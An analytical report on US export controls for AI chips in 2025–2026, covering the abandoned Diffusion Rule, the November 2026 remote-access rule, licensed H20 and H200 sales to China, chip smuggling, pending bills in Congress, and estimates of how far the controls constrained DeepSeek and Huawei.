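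Other companies could apply for national approval, one country at a time, if their government had an arrangement with Washington. Their allowance grew each quarter until 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS set the allowance one generation behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

| Route for middle-tier buyers | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
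| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single approved operator could have held more than six times the computing power allowed under its country's ordinary cap. The cap would have mattered most to companies that could not get approval or did not want to accept the conditions for it.

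Those conditions required operators to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Operators also had to plan against seizure of the chips, cut ties with China's military and remove advanced Chinese AI chips from their supply chains. They could not have windows in the main server areas, and they had to account for their chips twice a year. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they would show that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server.

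### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Companies based in the top tier were largely exempt if they stored the weights securely. BIS would deny licences for anyone else by default. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules, so a developer could not avoid it by training overseas.

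Approved operators could not train such a model outside the top tier, or for a customer based outside it. They could still rent out chips for running models and sell access through an API.

BIS did not control open weights. It also exempted closed models no better than the best open one, because keeping their weights secret would protect little. But the text defined this exemption by compute, covering a closed model only if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. Training R1 took only about a thirtieth of the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so on a literal reading the exemption would have covered no closed model above the threshold, even one worse than R1.

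### The dispute over the caps

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025) summarises BIS's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. In practice this meant keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. Gulf states could offer cheap energy and a lot of capital, but a government that hosts a cluster may be able to seize the chips or steal the model weights stored there.

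The rule's other main purpose was to stop diversion, in which someone buys chips in one country and passes them to a buyer who could not get a licence. Before it, an exporter could ship H100s to a Malaysian company without a licence, and BIS had little chance to ask where they would end up. Anthropic supported the rule and in April 2025 asked BIS to lower the small-order limit because smugglers could exploit it.

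Nvidia and Oracle led the opposition. Nvidia said the rule would squander America's technological lead and called it overreach by an administration with a week left in office. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that it would shrink the market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to China. That figure is hard to believe, because the uncapped countries probably already bought most of the chips. Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sold the chips and Oracle had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, a middle-tier country.

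The allies had a stronger complaint. Two EU commissioners objected on the day BIS published the rule, arguing that sales to Europe were an opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. The rule put Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, in the same tier as countries with close ties to Beijing. Microsoft asked the Trump administration to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards. This would have met most of the allies' objections but removed the limit on how much computing power could move abroad.

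Opponents also warned that capped countries would buy from Huawei instead. DeepSeek made this more plausible. Within two weeks of R1's release, Huawei's cloud service began offering the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a buyer could get both a strong model and the hardware to run it from China. In April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule, warning that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes.

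But Huawei had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. The danger was greater over the longer term, if governments facing caps on US chips had begun planning to buy from a Chinese supplier.

Supporters of export controls also cited DeepSeek as evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that developers use efficiency gains to build better models, so whoever has more chips still gains more from DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been an obstacle.

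The numbers gave each side some support. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s:

2,048 × 15,832 ≈ 32.4 million TPP

DeepSeek's cluster was only 20% larger than what a single middle-tier buyer could have imported each year without a licence. The rule could not have stopped a company in the middle tier from building a similar cluster, so it would have done little to prevent another R1. It could have limited clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, which developers want for larger models, experiments and serving many users at once. Amodei's argument better explains what the caps were for.

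### Dropped before it took effect

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" (quoted in NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

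Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day. Later in the week he and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, including 100,000 for the Emirati company G42. G42's annual share alone would have been twice the number of H100s that the ordinary cap allowed the whole country over three years. The administration evidently preferred to negotiate with each government, which gave it something to trade but left other countries with no clear idea of how many chips they could expect.

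On the same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology in breach of export controls, so a company that used them might break US law too. BIS first wrote that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but soon removed those words from the announcement. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. BIS had accepted the opponents' fear that buyers would turn to Huawei, and was now trying to discourage those buyers directly.

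### The gap for Chinese subsidiaries abroad

BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not first restore the text that the rule had replaced. From 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for the best AI chips wherever they bought them. The Diffusion Rule kept this headquarters test only for a weaker class of chips, because its new worldwide licence requirement already covered the best ones. When BIS set that requirement aside, nothing in the amended regulations clearly required a licence for a Chinese company's subsidiary to buy H100s in Malaysia and use them there.

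Taken literally, the same reading might have allowed unlicensed sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never accepted that and kept requiring licences for China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviewed some licence applications. The rules for subsidiaries elsewhere were less clear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a general lack of clarity after May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

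The administration drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026. On 31 May, more than a year after dropping the Diffusion Rule, BIS closed the gap by issuing guidance that these subsidiaries needed a licence.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could still use the chips without buying them. BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally rent H100s to a customer in Beijing even though Nvidia could not sell them to that customer.

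The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides case by case. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or in H100s:

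12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760

Chips in several data centres count together if the operator links them to work as one. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit is low enough to obstruct a frontier training run but still allows useful work. The estimates below assume 760 H100s running at the average speed DeepSeek got from its H800s when it trained V3.

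| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| A run at the old 10²⁶ threshold | 10²⁶ | 12 years |

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used 512 H800s, about 8.1 million TPP, so it would have fitted under the limit.

There are other ways around the control. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator has to know what its customer is doing with them. Because the control works through exports, it also does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. The Diffusion Rule acknowledged a similar problem, stating that approved operators would not be prohibited from renting out chips for inference unless equivalent limits applied to computers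 in the United States.

The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Japanese or German cloud company in Malaysia therefore needs a licence and Microsoft does not, though the Diffusion Rule treated both as trusted. Malaysia told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts told CNA that closer scrutiny could slow the industry.

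BIS published the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and NPR had not verified the claims about the relationship.

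NPR notes that the administration had resisted new limits on foreign access before the scandal. The scandal probably sped up the rule, but nobody writes 132 pages of export regulations in four days, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited". BIS also gave unusual credit for it to others. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for AI in general, under an executive order that Trump signed in September.)

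The November rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips on the way to permitted customers, and the worldwide reach of the controls on chips made abroad with American technology. It restored the older licence requirement for countries outside the top tier that had needed one before 2025, including the Gulf states. Of the Diffusion Rule's aims, it revives two, preventing diversion and limiting Chinese use of data centres abroad:

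| Aim | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent diversion | Worldwide licence, with caps for about 120 countries | Licences for five more countries, without caps |
| Limit Chinese use of data centres abroad | Approved operators could not train the largest closed models for Chinese customers | Licence above 12 million TPP for training or running models |
| Keep most computing power in the US and allied countries | Limits of 25%, 7% and 50% for approved operators | No equivalent |
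| Protect closed model weights | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Control removed |

The new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule on Chinese use of foreign data centres because it limits both inference and the training of smaller models. The Diffusion Rule let approved operators rent out chips for these uses. The change matters more now that reasoning models and agents use so much computing power after training. The Trump administration is less strict about where the largest clusters can be built. An American company can build its biggest data centre in Abu Dhabi if BIS grants the licences, with no fixed limit on its size.

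## The decisions on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then made H200 sales possible too. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing power. Officials presented both the restrictions and the sales as ways to stay ahead of China. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying either chip, and by the autumn of 2026 its import limits were holding back more H200s than American licensing was.

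### The H20, blocked in April and allowed in July

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below every limit in the 2023 rule. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China anyway. BIS kept its published limits but added a licence requirement for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, the two measures on which the H20 equalled or beat the H100. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese companies had been ordering more H20s since January to run DeepSeek's R1.

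Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

In July the administration reversed itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and on 14 July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". His second reason weakens the first, because a sale that helped the United States would hardly be a concession to China.

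On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China. He said he had asked for 20%, and called the H20 obsolete. The deal was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected that the deal gave the government a reason to approve sales that would strengthen Chinese AI. The payment also did not reduce the supercomputer risk that the administration had cited in April.

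The 15% share of H20 sales was worth little because Beijing did not want the chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors. In August officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator told them to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Lutnick's "addicted" remark had reportedly offended senior Chinese officials, though Beijing had been promoting Chinese chips for years before he made it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million.

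### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, some weeks after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take a 25% cut. He excluded the newer Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a rule in January. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

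The H200 was a much bigger step than the H20:

| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 times | Under 21,000 |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 times | Under 6,500 |
| Memory size (GB) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 times | None |

For inference, where memory speed can matter most, the H200 is only modestly better. The change in policy mattered more for training.

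Until January, BIS presumed it would deny any licence for these chips. Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026), it judges each application to sell to China on its merits if the chip is under both limits and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The last condition stops Nvidia from designing a new chip to fall just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

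An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. It must also certify that, for each chip model, the total processing power sent to China is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must certify that the buyer is not a military user, will not give one remote access, and screens its own customers. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their performance.

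The laboratory test is easy to enforce because it happens before the chips are exported. The conditions on use are much harder to check. BIS says it will routinely verify exporters' certifications, but exporters have to rely on what their Chinese customers tell them, and American inspectors can't freely visit data centres in China.

One condition could affect open-weight models. A buyer that rents out its H200s needs BIS's permission to transfer model weights trained on them to users not named in the licence. Taken literally, this would require a cloud company such as Alibaba to get permission before publishing a model trained on those chips, but the rule does not mention open release, and BIS may not have intended to cover it.

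The rule was also oddly inconsistent about location. Alibaba's suppliers could get a case-by-case review for H200s going to Hangzhou, but BIS would still deny licences by default for the same chips going to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia.

The US government collects its 25% through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Charging an import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form. The chips have to pass through the United States because the January rule limits the new review to chips exported from there. BIS applies a presumption of denial to H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

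### What reached China

Nvidia had shipped no H200s to China under the new policy by late February 2026. In May Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could apply to buy H200s for training but should use Chinese chips first for inference. They might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

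By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The processing power of the whole stockpile would be:

600,000 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

That is 12 times the three-year cap that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if these chips came through the licensed route, they count towards the 50% limit. To stay within that limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

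Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, called Hopper, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. This was about 2% of its revenue. An eight-chip H200 server had cost around 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or some $35,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. If Nvidia charged $30,000 per chip, the quarter's sales came to:

$2.4 billion / $30,000 = 80,000 chips

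This fits fairly well with several companies receiving 10,000 each. It does not fit with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would be worth $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have sold some of those chips in earlier quarters, or the chips may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors. The 600,000 figure could also be too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). With that many chips waiting in Hong Kong, there was little point in sending more, but politics probably affected the timing. Huang had resigned five days earlier over a relationship that raised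 national security concerns, and Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls and national security on the day of the announcement (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

### Smuggling

On the day Trump approved the H200, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of them to China. A Texas businessman had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up company. The month before, prosecutors in a separate case in Florida had charged four people over shipments of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

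The allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, are on a much larger scale. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang denied Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists basic facts he said he did not know or recall, including how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and what checks it had made on the company. The committee's Republican majority, which is hardly neutral, wrote this summary. Still, his denial is hard to rely on if he does not know how many chips Megaspeed bought.

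In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Prices in mainland China suggest that smugglers are not bringing in enough chips to meet demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices also make smuggling very profitable.

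### Dependence or denial

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that few Chinese companies will switch to Huawei as long as they can buy from Nvidia. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large project to Huawei's chips takes a lot of work. They expect the sales to leave Huawei with fewer customers to pay for its next designs and to give Washington control of a supply that China needs. Huang, whose company makes money on every chip it sells there, made the commercial version of this argument in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

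Opponents argue that the sales give China computing power, the one thing it is short of. If Chinese factories can make only a limited number of AI chips, and buyers take all of them, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The stockpile in Hong Kong is three times the 200,000 chips that Kessler had given as Huawei's maximum output for 2025. Senate Democrats made this argument when Xi visited Washington in September 2026 (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)), and many Republicans agree with them.

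The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing's cooperation, which it has not given. China's government reportedly planned to allow H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. That would give China much of the benefit of American chips while guaranteeing customers for Huawei. The threat to cut off supply had also weakened. Washington had already blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, even though Nvidia had designed it to comply with export rules, so Chinese buyers had good reason to prepare for another ban.

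Supporters of sales are right that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If the choice were theirs, these companies would apparently keep buying from Nvidia for years. But the Chinese government decides what they may import, and it has treated dependence on American chips as a danger.

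### The bills in Congress

Congress came close to restricting these sales in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and Congress left it out of the final law. BIS then put a similar idea into the January rule, through conditions on American orders and factory capacity, but it can change that rule at any time without Congress.

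A year later the politics had shifted. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it and two other bills to the final version, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance as part of it.

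| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Left out of the defence law in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
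| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to match the controls | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the use of chips over a network | Passed by the House in January 2026, but not one of the three bills in the package |

The OVERWATCH Act now also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, so it could write much of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do into law even if that bill doesn't pass. BIS had already restricted such use by regulation in November, but a law would be harder for a later administration to undo.

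None of the three bills would ban the H200 outright. Nvidia could start shipping it again if BIS granted licences, Congress did not block them and Beijing let the chips in. The Blackwell ban would limit Trump more, because he suggested in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip to China.

The Chip Security Act deals most directly with smuggling. A tracker could show that a server sold to a company in Singapore is now in Shenzhen, which a certificate signed at the time of sale cannot do. It would not stop a Chinese company from using a server that stays in Singapore, and it could strengthen Beijing's complaint that American chips are a security risk. Nvidia took a partial step voluntarily on 30 November, when it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government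 audits.

At the Senate hearing, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked Huang why he now supported it. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, partly blamed the government, asking how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both chambers still had to vote on the final defence bill, and Trump, who had approved the H200 sales a year earlier, would have to sign it.

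## Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

By December 2026 the United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China for more than four years, and both sides of the debate over their effect still cited DeepSeek as evidence. The company had nearly matched OpenAI's best public model despite the controls. Judging the controls requires knowing how much computing power they kept from Chinese companies and how much the loss affected Chinese models.

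### Four readings of DeepSeek

Many people concluded in January 2025 that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up Chinese AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure that May, saying they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He pointed to Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market, which had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports that in 2026 he put the share at zero and said the policy had "already largely backfired".

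Nvidia's market share is poor evidence of whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI. It falls whenever Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, whether Chinese companies replace the missing chips or go without.

David Sacks and the White House argued instead for keeping China dependent on American chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). That argument is about the future and could be right even if the controls had held DeepSeek back.

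Others replied that the controls had not yet taken full effect when DeepSeek bought its chips. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which had the full processing power of the H100 and, IFP notes, were on the market for nearly seven months before the October 2023 rule. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of DeepSeek's chips were not banned but should have been, some had shipped before a ban, and some were very likely smuggled. He took this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s.

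This defence can explain away any Chinese success as the result of a loophole. It does imply, though, that Chinese models should fall further behind as the old H800s age. By late 2026 they had not, and most estimates still put them four to eight months behind. But by then Chinese companies had also bought H20s, rented chips abroad and obtained smuggled ones, so nobody has seen how controls without these gaps would affect Chinese AI.

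A third reading is that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to be efficient. V3's workarounds for the H800's slow links support this, since a company with H100s would have needed them less. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears to agree. In a transcript of an investor meeting, leaked in July 2026 and translated by Momentum Works, he says American companies have not learned to cut costs as well because they don't have to. Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond when asked about it, according to Fortune (2026). The transcript is probably genuine, since Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round.

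However, V3's mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic would save any developer money. Amodei, who runs a competitor, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such savings, often around 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. He called V3 an expected point on a falling cost curve, with performance close to that of American models seven to ten months older. He also noted that American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods. If one company has ten times as many chips as another and both learn to get three times as much from each chip, the first still has a tenfold advantage. The controls would backfire in this way only if Chinese developers gained a lasting lead in efficiency large enough to make up for the chips they lost.

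The last reading is that the controls worked, because Chinese developers say they are short of chips, as Liang did in 2024. Two years later, Amodei told an interviewer that the heads of Chinese AI companies blame the embargo (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Executives whose products trail their rivals' have a reason to blame Washington, but Liang spoke of the shortage before R1 made him famous.

Chips are a serious constraint on DeepSeek, but the leaked transcript suggests they are not the only one. Liang discusses the compute gap, but when an investor asks about post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful product, he says the gap is mainly in high-quality labelled data, which American companies started collecting earlier. He says there is a limit "that isn't set by money or cards" (chips) to how fast DeepSeek can catch up on this data, and that half of its core researchers are working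 on labelling.

### How much compute China has

In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that China's share fell. Liang's figure is that China has 5% as much compute as the United States. That is a gap of 20 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 and 7 to 1 in the other two estimates.

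Not all of this gap comes from export controls, since American companies also spend far more. The clearest effect of the controls is on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, which measure processing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia relative to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
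| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will have Chinese-made HBM, and half will use slower memory instead. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

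These forecasts have wide margins of error, but even at the extremes Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at no more than 6% of Nvidia's. They also leave out smaller Chinese chip designers, as well as Google and other American ones.

Huang had an answer to this. In his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China could simply use four or ten times as many chips, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Huawei does try this. It plans to ship systems that link up to 8,192 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, although data travelling between distant chips may get stuck in shared connections. The bigger problem is that Huawei doesn't have the chips. To match Nvidia's output in 2026 it would need:

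23 million / 0.59 ≈ 39 million chips

The argument that controls help Huawei also conflates two policies. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers, and by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia on paper as China's largest source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Blocking sales of chipmaking machines and memory limits how much Huawei can make for those customers. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the controls, but he seems to have spoken too soon. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* judged that controls could at best slow efforts like Huawei's. Huawei's record so far fits that judgment, since it will make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025 but remain far behind.

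### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gives about 700,000.

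The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on research on tax evasion. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more of China's compute than all legal sources. On the central estimate, perfect enforcement would have left China with about a third less compute, if buyers had found no substitute.

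These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026, and no public estimate of the total seems to exist. Foreign hardware also matters a great deal for serving users. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that most of DeepSeek's tokens still came from Western hardware.

Amodei's long-term case for the controls depends on these totals. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could not get them, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and they might make that lead last. 404 Media quotes him calling well-enforced controls "the most important determinant" of whether this happens.

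China as a whole has arguably passed that mark already, since ChinaTalk puts its stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But many companies share that stock, and most are not trying to build such a system. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If what matters is how much computing power one developer can use at once, the controls are still a strong constraint.

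### DeepSeek's attempts to use Huawei chips

DeepSeek tried to train R2, its unreleased successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. This is the most specific public example of a shortage of American chips slowing a leading Chinese developer, though both accounts come from outsiders.

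The main obstacle was apparently software. Epoch AI describes the software tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

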